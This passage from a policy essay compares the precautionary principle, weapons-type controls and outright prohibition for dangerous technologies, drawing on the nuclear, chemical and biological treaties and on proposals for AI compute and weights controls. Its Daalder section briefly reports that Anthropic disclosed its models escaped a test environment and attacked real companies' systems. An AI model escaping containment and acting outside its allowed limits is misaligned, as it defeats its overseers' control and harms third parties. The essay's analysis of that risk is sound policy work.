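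The Wingspread Statement is vague about what those measures are. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, and arranging in advance to repair it. A factory owner could do any of these and claim to have taken precautions. The Statement is also unclear about how small a threat can be and still count. If putting a little weed killer on a kitchen garden counts, then almost everybody threatens the environment.

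The European Commission wrote its Communication after several food scares. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, and within days the Commission banned exports of British beef. Britain challenged the ban in the European Court of Justice and lost. The court ruled in 1998 that European institutions may protect people's health without waiting until the "reality and seriousness" of a risk become fully apparent.

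Under the Communication's procedure, officials first identify a possible harm, and scientists evaluate it as fully as they can, noting what they do not know. Officials should take account of the views of a credible minority of scientists. If the evaluation leaves too much uncertainty, politicians decide whether the risk is acceptable. They may ban a product, pay for research, warn the public or do nothing. Any measure must be in proportion to the level of protection they have chosen, and they must consider the costs of acting and of not acting.

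### Manson's structure

Turner and Hartzell explain that the philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in every version of the precautionary principle. A damage condition specifies the harm, and a knowledge condition specifies how much people have to know about whether the activity would cause it. When both conditions hold, the principle calls for a remedy. Changing any of these three parts produces a new version, which helps explain why people who argue about "the" precautionary principle so often have different versions in mind.

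| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German environmental law | Harm to the environment | Plausible or serious indications | Operators cut pollution, or refute the indications |
| Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Nobody may use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
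| Wingspread (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, with some causes and effects still unproved | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission (2000) | Harm incompatible with the chosen level of protection | A scientific evaluation that leaves the risk too uncertain | A political decision on whether to act, then proportionate measures open to review |

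In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) ranks versions of the precautionary principle from weak to strong. Under weak versions, such as Principle 15, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Strong versions, such as the Wingspread Statement, require action when there is uncertainty, and whoever proposes the activity has to show that it is safe. The Commission's version falls between them because it lets politicians impose strict measures but does not oblige them to.

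Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak versions of the precautionary principle. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will catch fire. The weak versions are still useful. Manufacturers of asbestos and cigarettes defended their products for years by saying that the science was unsettled, and a weak version would have taken away that excuse.

Strong versions are also more common than they appear from the arguments about them, at least for certain products. The European Commission notes that European law treats medicines, pesticides and food additives as hazardous until the companies that want to sell them have done the research to show otherwise. This works fairly well because regulators have agreed on what tests a company must run and what results are good enough. If a technology is so new that nobody knows what to test, a company might never be able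 to meet the burden of proof.

### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) makes the best argument for a strong version of the principle. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and his four co-authors would apply it only to actions that might cause severe harm worldwide, and would forbid those actions unless scientists were nearly certain they were safe. Their version covers far fewer activities than the Wingspread Statement but restricts them much more severely.

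Their argument starts with gambling. A gambler who loses a tenth of his money can win it back, but one who loses everything is out of the game. Probability theorists call the second kind of loss ruin. Someone who takes a small chance of ruin again and again will almost certainly be ruined in the end, even if each bet looks reasonable. If the chance of ruin each year is *p*, and it is the same every year and independent of what happened before, then

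chance of surviving *n* years = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%.

| Chance of ruin each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. The arithmetic supports this only if the risk stays the same. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth every year as people learn to make the technology safer. The chance of surviving forever is then about 90%. The remaining 10% chance of ruin is still alarming, but ruin is no longer inevitable, and a society might reasonably accept a small risk for a short time to escape a larger one.

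They also argue that a harm which lasts forever is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no benefit could outweigh it. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), imagines a fusion experiment that could give the world cheap, clean energy but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the Earth. He would go ahead, partly because the energy would reduce other risks. If doing without the energy also carries a tiny chance of ruin, both choices have an infinite expected harm, and people would have to compare the probabilities of ruin to choose between them.

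Taleb and colleagues draw a more useful distinction, between local and systemic harm. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but that doesn't cause other pedestrians to die, and may make them more careful. Infections and banking panics are systemic because they spread. Taleb and colleagues also put the difference in statistical terms. No human being weighs as much as ten average adults, so one heavy person hardly changes the total weight of a crowd, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion put together. Past experience is a fair guide to total harm when harms are distributed like weight. When they are distributed like wealth, a long quiet period is little evidence of safety, because a single event can do more harm than all earlier events combined.

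For this reason they do not apply their principle to small-scale nuclear power. An accident can be terrible, but experts have studied the danger at length and the harm stays within a region, so governments can weigh the risks and benefits in the ordinary way.

### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues would, however, put severe limits on genetically modified (GM) crops. Modified plants can breed with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the two. Almost everyone eats the products, and nearly 90% of American maize was GM by 2014. They argue that traditional breeding changes plants gradually, so a harmful variety dies out before it has spread far. An engineered variety can cover much of the world's farmland without going through that process.

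Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, replied that GM crops are not a single kind of thing. For decades plant breeders have also used radiation and chemicals to produce mutations, and people eat the resulting crops without special tests. One maize variety may tolerate a weed killer because of gene-splicing and another because of a mutation, yet Taleb and colleagues object only to the first. Tagliabue also complained that they had rewritten the precautionary principle. Under the Rio wording, uncertainty about a danger does not rule out protective measures, whereas their version forbids an action until its safety is nearly certain.

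Other critics disputed the idea that a modified crop could spread across the planet. The Parrott Lab, a crop research group at the University of Georgia, pointed out that no plant species grows everywhere, and that adapting a crop to even one new region takes more than a few genes. The journalist Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *GMO Alarmist Nassim Taleb Backs Out of Debate. I Refute Him Anyway*, added that centuries of breeding for high yields have made crops poor competitors in the wild. He also argued that caution can do harm, citing an estimate that a ten-year delay in bringing farmers Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of life in India alone.

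The evidence on health has also been reassuring. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

Taleb and colleagues respond to evidence of this sort by arguing that surviving a round of Russian roulette does not show that the gun is empty. They also dismiss the complaint that they are not biologists. They say that nobody who wants to understand the odds at roulette consults a carpenter, even though a carpenter knows more about building the wheel. The statistician Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked this reply.

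It is a good line, but it proves less than Taleb and colleagues need. A probabilist can work out what happens to a gambler who keeps betting on a wheel with one ruinous slot, but somebody has to examine the wheel to find out whether it has one. Taleb and colleagues themselves hold that scientists can establish whether a risk is systemic by studying how the harm would spread. For GM crops that is a question about plants, and on that question Taleb's critics have the stronger case.

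The argument fits the pandemic recipe far better. Viruses copy themselves and spread from person to person, so a single release could harm people all over the world. We don't have to assume an unknown mechanism. The harm would probably stop short of extinction, so it might not count as ruin in the strictest sense, but it would certainly be systemic.

### The paralysis objection

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples is an American dispute over arsenic in drinking water. The legal limit was 50 parts per billion, and the government had proposed cutting it to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. In the worst case, more than 100 people a year might die under the old limit. On the lowest estimate, the new limit would save about six lives a year.

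But the new limit might also kill people. Families who pay more for water have less to spend on other things, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, each $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the new limit could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Higher bills might also drive some households to private wells with more arsenic. Researchers dispute these estimates, but the strong version requires only a plausible possibility of harm, so it rules out both the old limit and the new one.

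Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only one of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people drove more as a precaution, which probably put them in more danger than the sniper did.

This is a serious objection to the version that Sunstein criticises, in which any plausible risk calls for strict regulation, however high the cost. Supporters of precaution can avoid it by applying the same test to the precaution as to the danger. If a rule covers only severe harms, and only when scientists can explain how they would happen, often only one of the two will meet its conditions. Publishing the pandemic recipe meets them. Keeping it secret might slow some vaccine research, a real drawback, but officials could still release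 it to selected laboratories later.

Taleb and colleagues similarly avoid paralysis by applying their principle only to systemic harm. This restriction helps less when both options carry a systemic risk. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal and add to global warming, so it has to compare the two dangers by some means other than the principle.

The European Commission avoids the problem by requiring officials to consider the costs of both acting and not acting, and telling them not to aim for zero risk. Its version of the principle is therefore less definite than the Wingspread Statement and leaves more to politicians' judgement. Sunstein himself allows that a revised principle could ensure that unlikely catastrophes get careful attention, and both he and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner later proposed rules for such cases.

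### Catastrophes on both sides

Manson made a similar objection to a version of the precautionary principle that he called the catastrophe principle, which holds that the bare possibility of an activity causing a catastrophe is reason enough to take precautions. He compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal punishment. The standard reply is that, for all anyone knows, there is a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution might lead to catastrophe. For example, stopping research on a virus might leave the world without a vaccine it later needs.

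Turner and Hartzell see a difficulty with the obvious remedy of demanding more than a bare possibility of harm. The more evidence a rule requires before it applies, the less useful it is when evidence is scarce, which is the situation people wanted it for. They doubt that anyone can make the precautionary principle precise without also making it implausible.

Critics are right that there is no clean line, but they may be asking for too much precision. People can understand how something would cause harm without knowing how likely that harm is, as with the pandemic recipe. The story about the missing vaccine is different, because someone would still have to say which vaccine and why only this research could have produced it. If someone could, the objection would deserve weight.

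Andy Stirling, who with Audley Genus drew attention to Collingridge's neglected advice, defends precaution differently, as a better way of investigating decisions rather than mainly a rule for making them. He points out that people may not know the probabilities that ordinary risk assessment relies on, may disagree about which outcomes matter, or may have failed to think of an outcome at all. When industry adopted chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators, for example, hardly anyone thought to ask about the ozone layer.

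For Stirling, precaution means widening the appraisal to include more possible effects, more kinds of people and, above all, more alternatives. In the late 1990s he and Sue Mayer asked a dozen people, including industry scientists and environmental campaigners, to compare several ways of growing oilseed rape, among them organic farming and GM crops under looser or tighter rules. The rankings depended heavily on which considerations each person thought relevant. A conventional safety assessment of the GM crop alone would not have shown this.

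Comparing alternatives is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, because it means looking at the risks of each. It helps less when time is short. A broad appraisal can take months and end in disagreement, and in the meantime somebody has to decide whether the activity may go ahead.

### Provisional measures

The Commission's answer is to restrict the activity provisionally if politicians judge the risk too high. Officials must then continue research and change or drop the restrictions if new findings justify it. Similarly, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and on animal and plant health let a country restrict imports on incomplete evidence, but require it to seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

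Precaution and adaptive regulation are compatible, because a regulator can begin with a strict rule and relax it as evidence of safety comes in, just as it can begin with a mild rule and tighten it. Starting strict gives a company that wants to sell a product a reason to pay for the safety research. But it also means that nobody learns much from ordinary use, which is how the problems with air bags and Epic's sepsis tool came to light.

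The ban on British beef worked roughly as the Commission intended. Britain changed how farmers fed cattle and how abattoirs handled carcasses, and the European Union (EU) began to relax the ban in 1999 and ended it in 2006. The EU also banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones in the 1980s. In 1998 the WTO ruled that the EU had not based that ban on a proper risk assessment. In 2003 the EU declared the ban on five of the hormones provisional but, unlike the ban on British beef, it was still in force twenty years later.

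A provisional measure can last this long because the Commission ties its review to scientific progress rather than a fixed date. In a trade dispute, someone can nearly always say that the science is incomplete. An expiry date, like the one on the 2010 share-trading rule, would force officials to defend the measure or let it lapse. That would probably be an improvement for beef hormones, but it would be dangerous for the pandemic recipe, because if officials missed a deadline and the restriction lapsed for a week, someone would have time to publish the recipe.

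## The case for weapons-type controls

The restrictions on enriched uranium and nerve gas are meant to permanently keep these materials from anyone who would misuse them. People have known for decades what the materials do, so nobody expects further research to end the restrictions. Supporters of weapons-type controls would similarly restrict other technologies that one government, group or person could use to cause a catastrophe. They cite the record of three treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which differ considerably in how they work and in their results.

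### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise not to help anyone else get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In exchange, they may use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, and countries that already have the technology promise to share it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Members without nuclear weapons have long complained that the five have not kept their promise on disarmament, since they still hold thousands of warheads.

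Weapons-type controls depend on a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine, skill or supplier that anyone building the dangerous technology must have. For nuclear weapons, the chokepoint is the explosive material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The basic physics is in textbooks, but producing the material requires large, expensive plants.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, checks this material much as auditors check a bank:

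1. A government declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it.
2. Plant operators keep records and report what comes in and goes out.
3. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the records.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it.
5. If the inspectors find a gap that nobody can explain, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

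The IAEA (2025) aims to notice within a month if roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb has gone missing. This takes a lot of work. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and checked over 1,400 facilities.

An audit can miss nuclear work that a government doesn't declare. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an optional agreement, the Additional Protocol, that lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work. If a country accepts it, the agency may eventually conclude that all the country's nuclear material, declared or not, is in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had reached that conclusion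 for 75 states, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The five recognised nuclear powers open only selected facilities to inspectors, as Nuclear Engineering International notes.

The promise to share technology has sometimes helped countries develop weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48 governments, keep common lists of sensitive equipment and agree on conditions for selling it.

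### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found that their plutonium samples did not match what the government had declared. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in October 2006. It had carried out six tests by 2017. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea as one of the agency's aims.

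The accounting worked in this case, because inspectors caught the discrepancy 14 years before the first test. But other governments could not agree on how to respond. A war would have put Seoul, within range of North Korean artillery, in great danger, and China was unwilling to let its neighbour collapse.

Iran never left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. In a 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons.

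By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this material, which Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency could give a precise figure because it had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 13 June, the day inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, Israel began bombing Iran. The United States joined the attack, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. European governments restored UN sanctions later that year.

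In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February. The heaviest fighting was over by April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Grossi said the inspections were "going to happen" (The Free Press Journal, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*).

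Five months later the inspectors were still waiting. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. It also did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). By early December the two countries were deadlocked over how to end the war and had no direct talks planned (The Times of Israel's *Vance meets Gulf officials to open communication channels with Tehran*).

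Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argues that the IAEA is blaming the victim. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, he says it lost track of the uranium because of attacks on sites under its inspection. The IAEA did lose track of the uranium after the attacks, but Iran is still legally obliged to account for it, and enrichment to 60% was hard to explain as a civilian project. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it ended the near-daily checks on how much uranium Iran had. It also gave other governments reason to worry that what they show inspectors might help someone choose targets.

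### Chemical weapons

Governments cannot control poisonous chemicals as tightly as plutonium, because industry uses enormous quantities of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical, including one not yet invented, counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. A waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that puts the same chlorine into bombs has broken the treaty.

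A rule about purpose is hard to inspect, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, that determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no use except as weapons. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have lighter rules because factories make them in bulk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects military sites and ordinary chemical plants. Members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the convention, which gives those countries a commercial reason to join.

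Any member can also demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but by 2025 none had done so. A false accusation would be embarrassing, and governments may fear that the accused member would demand an inspection in return.

Governments have eliminated an entire category of declared weapons while inspectors watched. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of these at an army depot in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

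A state's declaration of its chemical weapons can be incomplete. Syria joined the convention under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. International investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had used the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine in Douma in 2018, where 43 people died. Russia used its veto to end the first group of investigators' mandate, and the other members of the convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 further sites might have been part of the programme.

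Syria's use of chlorine also shows a limit of the general purpose criterion. The criterion made the attack on Douma plainly illegal, but it could not keep chlorine away from a government that needed it for clean water.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. It applies a similar test of purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. However, the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Members have also agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many fail to do so.

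Negotiators spent several years drafting an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. They had a point about catching cheats. Inspectors can account for uranium because nobody can turn a gram into a kilogram, but someone could steal a tiny sample of bacteria without anyone noticing and grow as much as they wanted.

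The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, committed the worst violation on record. It signed in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian drug developer. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

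Foreign inspectors might not have found everything, but their right to visit would have made a programme that size much harder to run, because it needed factories and test sites that people can find. One person following the pandemic recipe might need only a room, which even a good inspection system would probably miss.

### Smugglers and terrorists

Treaties bind governments but not smugglers or terrorist groups. In early 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries, some of which had no law against what they were doing.

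That April the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which applies to every UN member, including those outside the treaties. Governments may not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for such actors to produce, possess or use these weapons. They must also guard sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports. A committee collects reports on what each country has done. The resolution sets no penalty for a country that does little, and many poorer countries lack the staff to carry it out.

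### The parts in common

The three regimes use broadly the same six parts, though biological weapons controls lack some of them.

| Part | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Listed chemicals, though many are common in industry | Dangerous strains and some equipment, but nothing as scarce as plutonium |
| Declaration | Nuclear material and facilities | Weapons stocks and many chemical plants | Yearly reports that many members skip |
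| Inspection | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| Denial of supply | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Limits on trade with non-members, and shared export lists | Shared export lists |
| Enforcement | Referral to the Security Council, sanctions | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the Security Council | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Peaceful benefits | Nuclear power and medicine | Trade in chemicals | Shared research and materials |

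Most of the other parts depend on the chokepoint. Officials can ask for declarations only of things people can count, and a supplier's refusal to sell works only if the buyer cannot easily get the item elsewhere. The regimes are therefore much less useful against the pandemic recipe once it is public. The recipe is information, and export-control laws generally exempt published science. Officials would have to control the laboratory supplies a person needs to follow it instead.

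The peaceful benefits persuade countries without the weapon to accept a system that favours those with it. Sharing them also spreads some of the skills and equipment that a weapons programme needs, as the Indian test showed.

### How much credit the controls deserve

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

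The treaty probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 25 and nine, because some of those 25 countries would never have built a bomb anyway. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments did nothing, at a time when he was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests. A country that can build a bomb also may not want one. Sweden had a serious programme but gave it up in the 1960s, partly because the bomb would have been expensive and of doubtful use.

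Alliances also explain a good deal of the restraint. West Germany and Japan had the skills to build a bomb but relied on American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan began work on weapons in the 1970s, the United States used their dependence on it to make them stop. It could do this because inspections and spies helped reveal the work. Inspections also made restraint safer for other countries. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had rival nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to inspect each other, and both later joined the NPT.

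Technical difficulty probably mattered most for the weaker programmes. Iraq spent years and a great deal of money without completing a bomb. Libya bought equipment from Khan's network but never got it working properly, and gave up in 2003. Export controls also helped, by forcing both countries to buy in secret and often badly. But they do not explain the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists. It tried and failed to make biological weapons, then released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The chemical convention, with its inspections, was not yet in force, and far more people would have died if the sarin had been better made.

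Luck also helped. Iraq's programme became known because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. At Sverdlovsk, the wind carried the anthrax away from most of the city's million or so people.

Comparing the regimes helps a little in judging how well inspection works. Since the 1970s there have been more confirmed attacks with chemical weapons, which have an inspectorate, than with biological weapons, which do not. But generals have had little enthusiasm for biological weapons, which act slowly and may infect their own troops, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of inspection. Secret programmes are a better measure. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months of arriving, whereas the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological programme for well over a decade.

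The controls seem to have made weapons programmes slower, more expensive and easier to detect. That was often enough when a government was undecided or depended on a powerful ally, but not when it wanted the weapon badly enough to accept isolation. In every case, the controls also worked partly because the weapons were hard to build, and a new technology might remove that difficulty.

### Extending the model to AI

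*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the fullest proposal for applying these methods to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that AI systems with expert skills in virology or hacking would let small groups carry out attacks that once required a government. Part of their strategy concerns rivalry between the great powers, and another part, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

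Its first pillar is compute security. Developers train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make those chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat the chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Governments would license sales, track where the chips go and check that buyers still have them. Manufacturers would add features that help confirm a chip's location and disable it if it reaches unauthorized users.

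Under the second pillar, information security, companies would have to guard a model's weights (its trained parameters) against hackers and dishonest employees. They would be barred from publishing the weights of a model that could help cause mass deaths.

The third pillar is safeguards, technical measures that make a model less useful to an attacker, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Companies would also check who their customers are, so that the model could help a vaccine laboratory with work it would refuse to do for a stranger.

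The parallel with weapons is closest for chips, which are physical objects that come from a few suppliers and that inspectors can count. Weights are more like bacteria, because a thief can take a copy without leaving a gap in the inventory and then make more copies at will. The proposal therefore relies on a supply chokepoint, as nuclear controls do, but also faces the accounting problem of biological controls. Its second pillar has to prevent the first theft, because nobody could reverse it.

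The best argument for the proposal is that if AI could supply something like the pandemic recipe, only a few companies would at first have a model able to do it. Policing everyone who might ask for the recipe would be hopeless, but controls on those companies would cover all their users. Rival governments could also support these controls, since none wants terrorists to have such a tool. Although the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on very little in 1968, they worked together on the NPT.

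Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects to the comparison with weapons, arguing that a given AI ability soon becomes too cheap for weapons-type controls to contain it. Experts at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) found the nuclear analogy informative but incomplete.

Others would use the same tools to stop governments and leading companies as well as terrorists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that draws on the nuclear and chemical regimes. An international body would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. A register would record who holds the chips, limits built into the chips would block training runs above the cap, and auditors would look for violations afterwards.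 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes a treaty.

Unlike a policy against terrorists, these wider plans would need to give countries a reason to join. The NPT offered reactors and medical isotopes. A country that agreed never to train a powerful model would presumably want dependable access to other countries' models, and some assurance that those countries would not cut it off in a dispute.

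Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, points out in a 2026 essay, *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, that no government lets a private company build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. Yet Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that the most powerful AI systems may soon be more like nuclear material that could be turned into a weapon than like cars and aeroplanes. Daalder wrote just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment three times and attacked real companies' systems. He argues that if the people who build AI believe it is this dangerous, competition between companies is no way to govern it.

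Daalder admits that he has no tidy solution. He suggests that Anthropic could sell itself to the European Union instead of selling shares to the public, an idea he calls outlandish. He also acknowledges that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need rare material and large plants, whereas the barriers to advanced AI are falling quickly. He concedes, too, that governments have failed at this before. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. Daalder says the plan failed because it would have required the only nuclear power to give up its advantage. Soviet distrust mattered at least as much, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs.

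He is right that some things are too dangerous for private hands, and Resolution 1540 has made that principle binding on every country. But AI models, unlike warheads, have thousands of civilian uses, so a nuclear power station is a closer comparison. In 1946 American law gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material and the plants that made it. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954 and the fuel in 1964, under licence and with inspectors on site. A government could regulate AI in the same way, letting companies own their models while it decided how they must guard them and who else may have a copy.

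## The case for prohibition

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which aims to build machines molecule by molecule. Building a nuclear bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought that in the newer fields knowledge alone might one day be enough, and small groups could then cause destruction on a scale that only governments had managed before. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, germs and self-copying machines could also keep multiplying after release.

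Joy proposed relinquishment, his term for giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. The American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons encouraged him. He admitted that inspectors would have to look inside private businesses, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to take something like a doctor's oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

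Researchers carried on in all three fields. Genetic engineering has since produced vaccines and treatments for inherited diseases, while nobody has built the self-copying machines. Joy had not explained how to tell which lines of research to give up, and a ban on all genetic engineering would have led to a great many deaths. Supporters of prohibition needed to explain more exactly what makes a technology too dangerous to have.

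### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

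Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

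Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If he had convinced the American government to close every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery anyway.

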